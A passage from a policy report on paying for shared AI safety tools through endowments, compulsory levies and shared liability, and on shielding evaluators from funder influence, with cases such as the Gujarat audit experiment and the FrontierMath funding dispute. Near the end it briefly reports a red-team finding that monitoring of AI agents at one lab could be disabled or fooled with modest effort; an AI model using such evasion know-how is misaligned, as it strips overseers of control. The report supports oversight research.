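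Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on computing power remaining the main source of AI progress. It also depends on the countries that control the chip supply agreeing to use it this way. Belfield expected the institutions to take years or decades to set up. The plan also includes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to train frontier models together. Its members would have to agree on common safety tests. The partnership would cost far more than any tool, and it is no reason to delay funding a tool.

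Wallsten would rather keep the money away from governments altogether. He proposes an independent institute with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, paid from an endowment that donors could never take back. It would study how rules and incentives affect AI developers. It wouldn't test models, so it wouldn't compete with CAISI or the UK institute. The endowment is the useful part for a tool maintainer, because a government willing to fund the work now could pay once, and its successor couldn't cut the budget.

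Permanent funding is expensive. If an endowment can safely spend 4 percent of its value each year, Wallsten's institute needs an endowment of $300 million, the 300-task suite about $30 million, and the AI Incident Database about $5.3 million, excluding hosting costs. A single legislature could plausibly endow the database, but it would give up the power to stop paying. The founding documents would therefore need to provide another way to replace a maintainer who let the records go stale.

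## Designing a compulsory levy

A levy takes money from the firms that benefit from shared tools or create the risk, instead of from donors or taxpayers. The law requires a defined group of firms to pay, so none of them can avoid contributing by waiting for others to pay. It also reserves the proceeds for a stated purpose.

In the four-lab model, a levy could make the labs pay $40 million a year, the amount that is best for the labs and the public combined. Compared with voluntary giving, the labs would lose $2.3 million as a group, and the public would gain $27.7 million.

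New York has already passed a levy on AI developers. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large frontier developers share the cost of a new state oversight office. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office will collect reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public and publish anonymised summaries every year from 2028, so the developers will be paying for something close to an official incident database.

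The office is still small. It got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and had opened registration for developers by mid-November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### What existing levies charge

Other industries have paid levies for decades, and their experience helps with the main design choices: who pays, on what basis, how much, who is exempt, who collects the levy, and what the money may be spent on.

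| Levy | Who pays | Basis | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug review | Drug companies | Each application and each approved product | About $1.5 billion (2027, before adjustments) |
| US nuclear regulation | Licence holders and applicants | Hours of work, plus an annual fee | $818.8 million (2026) |
| US audit regulation | Mostly listed companies | Market value | About $375 million (2025) |
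| British gambling levy | Licensed operators | 0.1 to 1.1 percent of stakes minus winnings | About £100 million (forecast) |
| EU platform supervision | Very large platforms and search engines | Number of EU users, with a cap linked to profit | About €45 million (2023) |

US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded work, from the firms it regulates. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) deducts $152.6 million from a budget of $971.5 million for work that taxpayers fund, such as international activities. The agency charges $337 an hour for services to particular firms and divides the remaining cost among licence holders. The annual fee for each of the 95 operating reactors is $5,554,000.

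The total is fixed, so each payer's bill depends on how many others share it. The Palisades plant in Michigan recently rejoined the operating group. If it had not, each of the other 94 reactors would owe about $59,000 more.

Payers also pay for an agency's inefficiency. The budget behind the NRC's hourly rate fell by 3.3 percent, but the rate rose from $318 to $337, mainly because the agency lost staff and spread its overheads over fewer hours. The NRC has now capped its charges for some reviews. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Public Comments* supports fee reform in general but disputes that these caps will make the agency more efficient.

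Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reviews since 1992. An application with clinical data will cost $4,600,753 in the 2027 fiscal year, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) explains that the FDA calculates this fee from the average number of fee-paying applications over ten years, so one unusual year has little effect on it. Companies also pay a yearly fee for approved products.

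The FDA can charge for each application because nobody may sell a new drug without its approval. A similar fee for testing each AI model would work badly in the United States, where developers submit models voluntarily and could pay less by submitting fewer. A yearly charge on each developer avoids this problem.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Listed companies, rather than the auditors, pay most of its costs in proportion to their market value, and those worth less than $75 million pay nothing. Brokers and dealers pay a small part. An AI levy could similarly charge banks, hospitals and other large users of AI for an incident database, since they benefit from learning which products have failed. But there are thousands of such users,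 so it would be much cheaper to start with the labs.

### How Britain replaced voluntary gambling payments

British gambling companies used to choose how much they gave to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Their licences required a yearly contribution but set no minimum, and some companies gave as little as £1. The main recipient, the charity GambleAware, received about £50 million in the year to March 2024, mostly from the largest companies. Like lab A in the four-lab model, those companies paid for a benefit that their smaller competitors shared.

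In 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England stopped accepting GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics, partly because patients were uneasy about treatment funded by the industry. Treatment services also couldn't plan far ahead, because a company could change its donation every year.

In 2005 Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy on gambling operators, but the levy didn't begin until April 2025. Most online operators pay 1.1 percent of what customers stake minus what they win back, while casinos and high-street bookmakers pay 0.5 percent. The Gambling Commission collects the money. Half goes to treatment through the NHS, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.

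The levy roughly doubles the funding and lets public bodies decide how to spend it. It is too early to tell whether it has reduced gambling harm. The change also led GambleAware to announce in 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026, and charities that had relied on it had to seek new funders. A government that replaces voluntary payments for AI tools should therefore keep existing maintainers funded until the new collector is ready to pay them.

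The delay from 2005 to 2025 also shows that a reserve power can go unused for years. A legislature that lets ministers impose an AI levy if voluntary funding fails should set a minimum sum and a deadline, so that the levy applies automatically if contributions fall short.

### Revenue, capital spending or training compute

A company's bill can vary enormously with the contribution base, the quantity used to set each payer's share. Suppose a levy must raise $30 million from three invented companies. A technology giant has revenue of $400 billion, including $20 billion from AI, and capital spending of $150 billion. An independent lab earns $30 billion, all from AI, but spends only $5 billion on capital because it rents most of its computers. An open-weight developer, which lets anyone download its models, has $1 billion in revenue and $1 billion in capital spending. The three account for 40,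 50 and 10 percent of training compute, the number of calculations used to train models.

| Contribution base | Technology giant | Independent lab | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue | $27.8 million | $2.1 million | $0.07 million |
| AI revenue only | $11.8 million | $17.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Capital spending | $28.8 million | $1.0 million | $0.2 million |
| Training compute | $12.0 million | $15.0 million | $3.0 million |

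Total revenue is the hardest of these to disguise because large companies already have auditors check it. But a levy on total revenue would also charge a large technology company for its advertising and online shopping income. Counting only AI revenue seems fairer, but the company could add an AI assistant to its office software and attribute almost none of the price to AI. A levy law could prevent this by counting a standard share of the price of bundled products as AI revenue, which a company could reduce only with audited evidence.

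Profit would be a poor base for the levy. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

Companies could easily avoid a levy based on capital spending, the measure used in one proposal for a voluntary fund, by renting data centres. The law could count long rental contracts as capital spending, but it would then have to deduct them from the owner's total so that two companies don't pay for the same data centre.

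Training compute is closer to the risk, since the models trained with the most compute are usually the most capable. But developers can reduce their levy by finding more efficient training methods, even if the resulting model is just as dangerous. For this reason, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls compute "an imperfect proxy for capability" and recommends that regulators review the threshold regularly. New York counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so developers can't lower the count by splitting one large run into stages, though outsiders still can't easily verify the total.

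PYMNTS reports that a broader tax on computing power has attracted economists and investors. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag, 2026) opposes the tax and traces the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots.

A levy could also be charged on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Representative Greg Casar argued in The American Prospect that companies already count tokens to bill their customers. A token tax would cover heavy use of older models, which a levy on training would miss. But models divide text differently, so the same document can contain more tokens for one model than for another.

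A levy that funds shared tools is probably best charged on AI revenue, with training compute used only to decide which developers it covers. Errors in measuring compute would then matter only for developers near the compute threshold.

### Setting the total and the exemptions

A levy charged at a fixed percentage of AI revenue raises more money as the industry grows, even if the tools cost no more, while a levy with a fixed total raises only the amount in a published budget. Suppose the tools cost $20 million a year and the payers' combined AI revenue is $100 billion, which makes the rate 0.02 percent. If revenue doubled, the same rate would raise $40 million, while a fixed total would cut the rate to 0.01 percent.

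A levy that raises a fixed total suits tools with predictable costs, provided the total can rise with the workload. The law could tie the total to the number of incident reports and new models, up to a limit, so that maintainers don't fall behind as the National Vulnerability Database did.

Labs might pass the levy on to customers, but at 0.02 percent it would add less than half a cent to a $20 monthly subscription. A yearly bill is also less likely to affect prices than a tax on each token, because serving one more customer doesn't increase that year's bill.

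Exemptions for small firms matter more, since a flat fee that is trivial for Google could stop a new competitor. New York's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. ARI uses a similar compute threshold but replaces the revenue test with a minimum of $100 million in yearly training costs, so its version, unlike New York's, would cover a well-funded lab that hasn't sold anything yet. New York's first version also relied on computing, before the legislature switched to revenue (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

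Either threshold creates a cliff if the levy applies to the whole amount once a firm crosses it. At a rate of 0.02 percent, a developer with revenue of $499 million would pay nothing, but one with $510 million would owe $102,000. If the levy applied only to revenue above $500 million, the second developer would owe $2,000.

Open-weight developers don't need a separate exemption, because small ones fall below the revenue threshold and large ones can afford to pay. A company could also abuse such an exemption by releasing one old model to qualify. Open weights have benefits, such as letting researchers study a model directly, but a government can reward those with grants and still charge the developer.

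Someone has to cover the cost of exemptions. At the NRC, taxpayers fund $10.4 million of relief for small firms and $13.7 million for nonprofit educational institutions. This is a reasonable use of public money, because other payers would resent funding their competitors' discounts.

### Collecting from labs at home and abroad

An existing regulator can usually collect a levy more cheaply than a new body. New York gave the job to its Department of Financial Services, which already bills banks and insurers for their own supervision. A developer that pays late can owe the unpaid bill plus a penalty of the same amount. Failing to register costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large lab might barely notice. A stronger sanction bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they register and pay.

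That rule also covers foreign labs whose models operate in New York. A Chinese developer with customers there would owe its share if it met the revenue threshold. But anyone in the state can download an open-weight model from another website, and New York has little power over a developer with no office or bank account in the United States.

Third parties can help enforce a levy, as auditors do for the PCAOB. Auditors cannot give a company a clean audit opinion while its PCAOB fee is overdue, so the company has to pay if it wants to keep investors' trust. An AI levy could require cloud companies to check that a foreign developer has paid before hosting its models commercially. This would reach most business customers, but not people who run the models on their own machines.

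### A court case about the wrong kind of document

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for their own supervision. The European Commission estimates its supervision costs for the year and divides them among the services, based mainly on each one's average number of monthly users. No company has to pay more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual net income.

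The cap protects companies with low profits, but it reduces the bill to zero for any company that makes a loss. Meta complained that some platforms with many users paid nothing and left the others to make up the difference. An AI levy with the same cap would exempt OpenAI and Anthropic while they remained unprofitable.

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, and the EU's General Court ruled in their favour on 10 September 2025. The Commission had set out, in decisions addressed to individual companies, its method for counting users. The court found this method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

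Two of the world's richest companies successfully challenged the fee decisions because an essential formula was in the wrong legal document. They didn't get their money back, and the court kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

New York's law has a similar gap, because it divides the cost "in pro rata shares" without specifying what the shares are proportional to. The wording allows equal shares, shares of revenue or shares of computing, and the table of three companies shows how much money depends on the choice. The state should put its formula in a formal regulation before it sends the first bill.

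### When a fee becomes a tax

In the United States, a fee generally pays for a service or for regulating the payer, while a tax raises money for the public's benefit. An agency can charge some fees under general laws, but only Congress can impose a federal tax.

One of those general laws, passed in 1952, lets agencies recover the cost of services to "identifiable recipients", according to the NRC's fee rule. The Supreme Court read that law narrowly in a 1974 case about cable television, holding that a regulator could charge companies for the value of what they received but not for the cost of protecting the public. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could therefore have a good case for charging a lab that asks it to test an unreleased model. It would have a much weaker case for billing labs for a public incident database unless Congress passed a new law.

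Congress has wide freedom to write such a law. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld fees that fund federal pipeline safety work, and held that Congress may delegate the power to set such charges whether they count as fees or taxes. The pipeline law named the payers, listed the permitted bases for the fees, such as miles of pipeline and revenue, and capped the total at 105 percent of the programme's appropriation. In June 2025 the court also upheld the payments that phone companies make towards service for rural areas and poor households. An AI levy that copied the pipeline law's limits would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge.

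In California, a charge that exceeds the reasonable cost of regulating the payer generally counts as a tax and needs a two-thirds vote in both legislative chambers. New York's levy covers only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, which makes it easier to defend as a fee. That limit also means the levy can pay for incident reporting but probably can't fund a test suite for labs everywhere.

### Keeping the money for its purpose

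Governments sometimes divert levies from their intended purpose. The Federal Communications Commission has repeatedly found that New York did this with phone charges meant for 911 emergency services. Money from an AI levy should go into a separate account that the government can legally spend only on named types of work. Any large surplus should reduce the next year's bills, so that the government isn't tempted to divert it.

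A government can also keep a levy intact while cutting its own contribution. The drug-fee law guards against this by requiring the FDA to spend a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review before it can use the fees. A law creating a levy for AI tools could similarly require the government to maintain its existing spending on CAISI.

Fees don't necessarily free an agency from the yearly budget process. During the shutdown in October and November 2025, the FDA couldn't accept new applications that required a fee, because Congress hadn't authorised it to collect that year's fees. The PCAOB avoids this problem because it collects its fee outside the appropriations process, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget. Even so, the House voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, although the Senate dropped the plan.

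Payers can gain influence when a levy has to be renewed. Congress must reauthorise the FDA's drug user fees every five years, and the current law runs until September 2027 (FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*). Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Companies can use these talks to demand faster reviews, and the FDA can't easily refuse while much of its staff depends on the next agreement. A permanent AI levy with a regular public review would give labs less leverage.

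### Who wants to tax AI

Many people have proposed taxing AI, but most of the money would go to jobs or direct payments to the public. Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* explains that governments fear losing taxes on wages, which fund much of their social spending. The US government expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes.

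Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs in August 2026 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The bill would tax AI tokens to fund a new federal agency that creates jobs. The money could pay for housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The tax rate would depend on unemployment, which makes sense for a jobs programme but not for safety tools, since AI could become more dangerous while unemployment stayed low. Gates also suggested taxing tokens in August 2026 (TaxProf Blog, *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*).

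Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity for data centres. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* puts the projected revenue at $1.76 billion a year, to be used for purposes such as public lands and affordable housing. One percent of that would be $17.6 million, enough to maintain about 15 of the 300-task test suites budgeted earlier.

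Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent that AI companies would pay in their own shares. It would apply to companies with yearly gross receipts of at least $200 million and would finance payments to Americans (Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026)). Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use taxes on technology companies to help workers (Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026)). Senator Elizabeth Warren is another leading supporter of taxing the industry, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

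These politicians have much larger aims than paying for test suites, and a safety levy could easily get lost in one of their bills. New York's approach is more promising for maintainers because it links a modest charge to a specific job. But a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, could override New York's law and two similar state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that the draft would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $100 million a year in public spending.

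### Making labs liable for one another's accidents

A government could also give labs a reason to fund safety tools without collecting money in advance. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one lab causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier labs pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

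The model for a compulsory levy is the guaranty associations that US states run for insurance. When an insurer fails, other insurers pay its customers' claims up to certain limits. Friedman argues that AI labs also need a backstop because none could pay for the worst disasters. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A lab that could never pay such sums has too little reason to prevent harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

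Under shared liability, a lab would also benefit financially when its rivals became safer. Friedman expects labs to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps form a joint insurer that charges careful members less. He would add an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

Even a large incentive may not overcome free-riding. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that a lab causes $30 billion more damage than it can pay for. The expected cost to the other labs is $30 million a year. A tool that cuts the risk by a tenth would save them $3 million. A lab with a quarter of the liability would save $750,000, so it wouldn't buy the tool alone for $1 million. Four such labs would gain by buying it together, but each would still prefer the others to pay.

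The usual objection is moral hazard, the temptation to take more risks when others bear part of the loss. Friedman's main answer is that a lab must use up its own money before its rivals pay anything. He sees a drawback if the failing lab is about to make an important safety discovery, or if a less careful company might buy its staff and technology. The government could instead set a fixed threshold, or treat the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible lab must repay. He also notes that the public already bears this moral hazard whenever a bankrupt company leaves victims unpaid. Under his plan the other labs would bear it instead, and they would have more reason to press a rival to change the more reckless they believed it had become.

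That last argument assumes labs can see what their rivals are doing. But labs keep much of their safety work secret, so the law would have to give them, or an auditor acting for all of them, a right to inspect. It would also need to cap each lab's yearly payments, or one reckless company could bankrupt a careful one. Existing labs might use their shared exposure as a reason to keep new companies out.

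Friedman acknowledges that the plan depends on courts finding labs liable. If plaintiffs can't prove that an AI model caused the harm, the other labs have nothing to fear. Some catastrophes could also exceed what the whole industry can pay.

Shared liability therefore can't replace a levy for a maintainer who has engineers to pay this month. The government could combine the two by lowering the liability share of labs that contribute to common tools and raising it for labs that don't. In the example above, a lab with a quarter of the liability has an expected cost of $7.5 million a year. Cutting its share by 20 percent would save it $1.5 million a year, more than the whole price of the tool.

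## Keeping those who pay from shaping the results

No matter how labs pay for shared tools, some of the money will go to people who test the labs' own models. A lab wants those tests to make its models look good, and it can influence the tests without asking anyone to lie.

### How a payer can influence a test

The simplest way for a payer to shape the results is to choose the evaluator. A lab with several to choose from can hire whichever was most lenient last time, and the evaluators know it. A payer can also choose what to test. If a lab pays only for tests of dangers it has already dealt with, the published results may all be true but still give a misleading overall picture. Sponsors of the AI Incident Database could gain some of this power through their say in its development.

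A lab with early access to the test questions can train on them. It can also test every experimental version of a model on them and keep the changes that raise the score. A payer who controls publication can release good results and delay bad ones.

The hope of future work can influence an evaluator even if the current contract is fair. Koivula and Tlaie warn about repeat contracts, evaluators who own shares in a lab, and evaluators who later take jobs at companies they tested. Their example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud while auditing Enron, a client that also paid it millions in consulting fees. Drug companies have similar leverage over the FDA whenever the fees they pay it come up for renewal.

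### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this influence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution three times a year. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

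The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

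Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

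The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This estimate is less certain than the change in reporting, because it falls to 0.11 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme 1 percent of readings.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the changes together, thinking that they depended on one another. A central pool without random assignment would still let plants look for lenient auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover real measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had no comparison group without it.

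Rotating auditors had not been enough to keep the old system honest. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, but the plant still chose the next auditor.

### What carries over to AI

Rechecking is the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a randomly chosen fifth of an evaluator's tasks on the same version of the model. For the 300-task suite budgeted earlier, this would add about $39,000 to the yearly computing bill.

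The accuracy bonus is harder to copy for AI testing. Two chemists who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent AI testers may not, because scores depend on the tools and computing power they give the model. A bonus for matching the second team's results could punish a tester who found a better way to bring out a dangerous ability. Paying the bonus only for tests with a fixed procedure would be safer.

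Random assignment also needs enough evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can test frontier models for severe risks. The plants also couldn't easily refuse an audit, since the regulator had cut off electricity or water at about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. An American lab can decline to give an evaluator access.

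The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't test a pool funded by the audited companies, which might demand a say in who gets the work.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A funder's early access to a test can damage trust in it even without proof of cheating, as happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25 percent, when other models scored less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper the same day, but did not explain what OpenAI could see.

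In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

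Epoch's statement doesn't give the price. One LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, but this estimate is only a rough guide to what OpenAI paid.

Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly. But the contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch told only some of the more than 60 mathematicians who had worked on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that openness with them should have been a non-negotiable part of the agreement.

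OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters pointed out that the promise would not stop OpenAI from using the problems to compare experimental models, an advantage its rivals did not have.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-out problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better tools, more computing power or a different selection of problems. These would be legitimate reasons for a gap, but anyone who had relied on OpenAI's figure would have expected too much of the public model.

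Tests of later models give no clear sign of leakage. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro, like GPT-5.4 Pro, did better on the problems hidden from OpenAI, solving 50 percent of them and 18 percent of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others, Epoch AI reported. Leakage could cause a gap in that direction, but the held-out group had only 53 problems, so a gap under about 15 percentage points could easily be chance. The comparison also can't show whether a lab used the visible problems to choose better training methods, because those methods would raise its scores on the hidden problems too.

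Epoch has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. For Tier 4, it withheld 20 entire problems from OpenAI, including the questions. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) now states OpenAI's funding and access beside its chart of the scores, so readers unfamiliar with the dispute can still see the conflict of interest.

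Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems that Epoch launched in July 2026 and owns alone. A program checks each proposed solution, and there are no known answers to leak. Epoch sells access to these programs to anyone, which formally ends OpenAI's exclusive position, but OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

### Which payments evaluators accept

Three well-known evaluators have very different rules about money from labs.

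| Evaluator | Money from AI labs | Other ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free use of models, including unreleased ones |
| Apollo Research | Market price for each evaluation | No side grants or investments from companies it tests |
| Epoch AI | Fees for some projects, alongside donations | Early access to some models; shares in AI and chip companies |

METR has the strictest rule. Its *Why donate?* says it can't accept gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier written that METR was open to donations from lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The stricter rule has not left METR short of money. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months.

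Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it. These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but a lab that dislikes Apollo's findings can still hire another evaluator next time.

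Epoch AI gets most of its money from donors but has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Support us*, the organisation looks for full editorial independence when choosing projects, and charges at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients.

Whether free access counts as payment depends on its use. A lab that lets METR run a model to test it is supplying the thing being tested. But METR also uses "significant free tokens" for its own research and engineering. It would otherwise have to buy these tokens, so a funder should count them as a donation, valued at the public price.

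A charity can pay for computing instead. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch $600,000 for this purpose, enough to run the 300-task suite for three years.

Charitable funding can't buy access to unreleased models, so even a well-funded evaluator has a reason to keep labs happy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an unusually candid account of this dependence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and could not veto its public report, though some earlier agreements had required company approval. However, the companies could remove confidential details, and any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

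METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected its decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions.

### Six safeguards and their costs

The table shows six safeguards applied to the 300-task suite, which costs $1,184,060 a year. The costs of administration, handovers, legal work, record-keeping and fundraising are assumptions.

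| Safeguard | Extra cost per year | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled payment | $59,000 for administration | A lab also hires the evaluator for other work |
| Random or rotating assignment | $33,000 for a handover and $39,000 for rechecks | Scores jump when the evaluator changes |
| Held-out questions | $85,500 to replace half of 60 extra tasks | A model does much better on questions its developer has seen |
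| Publication rights | $20,000 for legal work | An evaluation starts but no report appears |
| Conflict disclosure | $2,000 for record-keeping | An outsider reveals a conflict first |
| Limit on each payer's share | $50,000 for fundraising | The work would stop if one payer left |

Together they add about $290,000, or roughly a quarter of the suite's yearly cost. A funder who can't afford them all could start with disclosure and publication rights, which cost little and make other problems easier to notice.

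Under pooled payment, the fund chooses and pays the evaluators, as the proposed AI Assessment Fund would. The fee has to be high enough to cover careful work, and the Gujarat researchers paid nearly twice the usual price. The fund should also ban side contracts, since a lab could otherwise reward a lenient evaluator with consulting work.

The fund can draw each lab's evaluator from a list of qualified candidates and repeat the draw every few years. Labs should be able to object to an evaluator for a specific reason, such as poor security, but not to choose the replacement. A jump in scores after a change of evaluator may only mean that the new evaluator has better methods. The fund can check by having the new evaluator repeat some tests with the old procedure.

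The cheapest way to hold out questions is to show payers none of them. If payers must see the original 300, the fund will need extra hidden questions. Sixty would cost $171,000 to write and check in the first year, but would reveal only score gaps of about 14 points or more. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 140. Questions also pass through a lab's computers whenever someone tests its model there, so the contract should forbid the lab from keeping or studying them.

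Publication rights let the evaluator publish without the lab's approval. The lab still needs a chance to correct errors. METR, for example, gave companies a week to review a draft of its report. The published report should mark each redaction. The fund should announce every evaluation when it begins, so that no company can withdraw unnoticed. Some labs will refuse these terms, so the fund may at first get to test fewer unreleased models.

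A disclosure should state who paid, how much, who can see the questions and who can change the report. Contributors need this information before they start work, and readers need it beside every score. Evaluators may want to keep some of it private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover funding and relationships with labs as well as technical secrets. A grant agreement can specify which of these facts must be public.

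A 25 percent limit would let each payer give the suite up to $296,015 a year, including free computing, and would require at least four payers. The limit matters most for companies whose models the suite tests, but a research group can also depend heavily on one charity. Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96 percent of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. A charity doesn't sell AI models, but it can influence which questions researchers study. For charities, long grants with plenty of notice are a more practical protection, because a 25 percent limit would have forced Epoch to turn down most of its funding.

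### Would independent evaluators lose access?

Evaluators who keep their distance from labs may know too little to test them well. *Progress Report* (2026) credits METR's deep access in early 2026 with letting it state limits on the risk without the caveats of earlier projects. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitoring of AI agents with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. An outsider with only the public version of a model could not have learned either fact.

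But METR got this access without taking the labs' money. Labs can have other reasons to let evaluators in, such as finding faults or reassuring regulators, but they need to trust an evaluator's security. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A fund that wants access to unreleased models should pay for good security.

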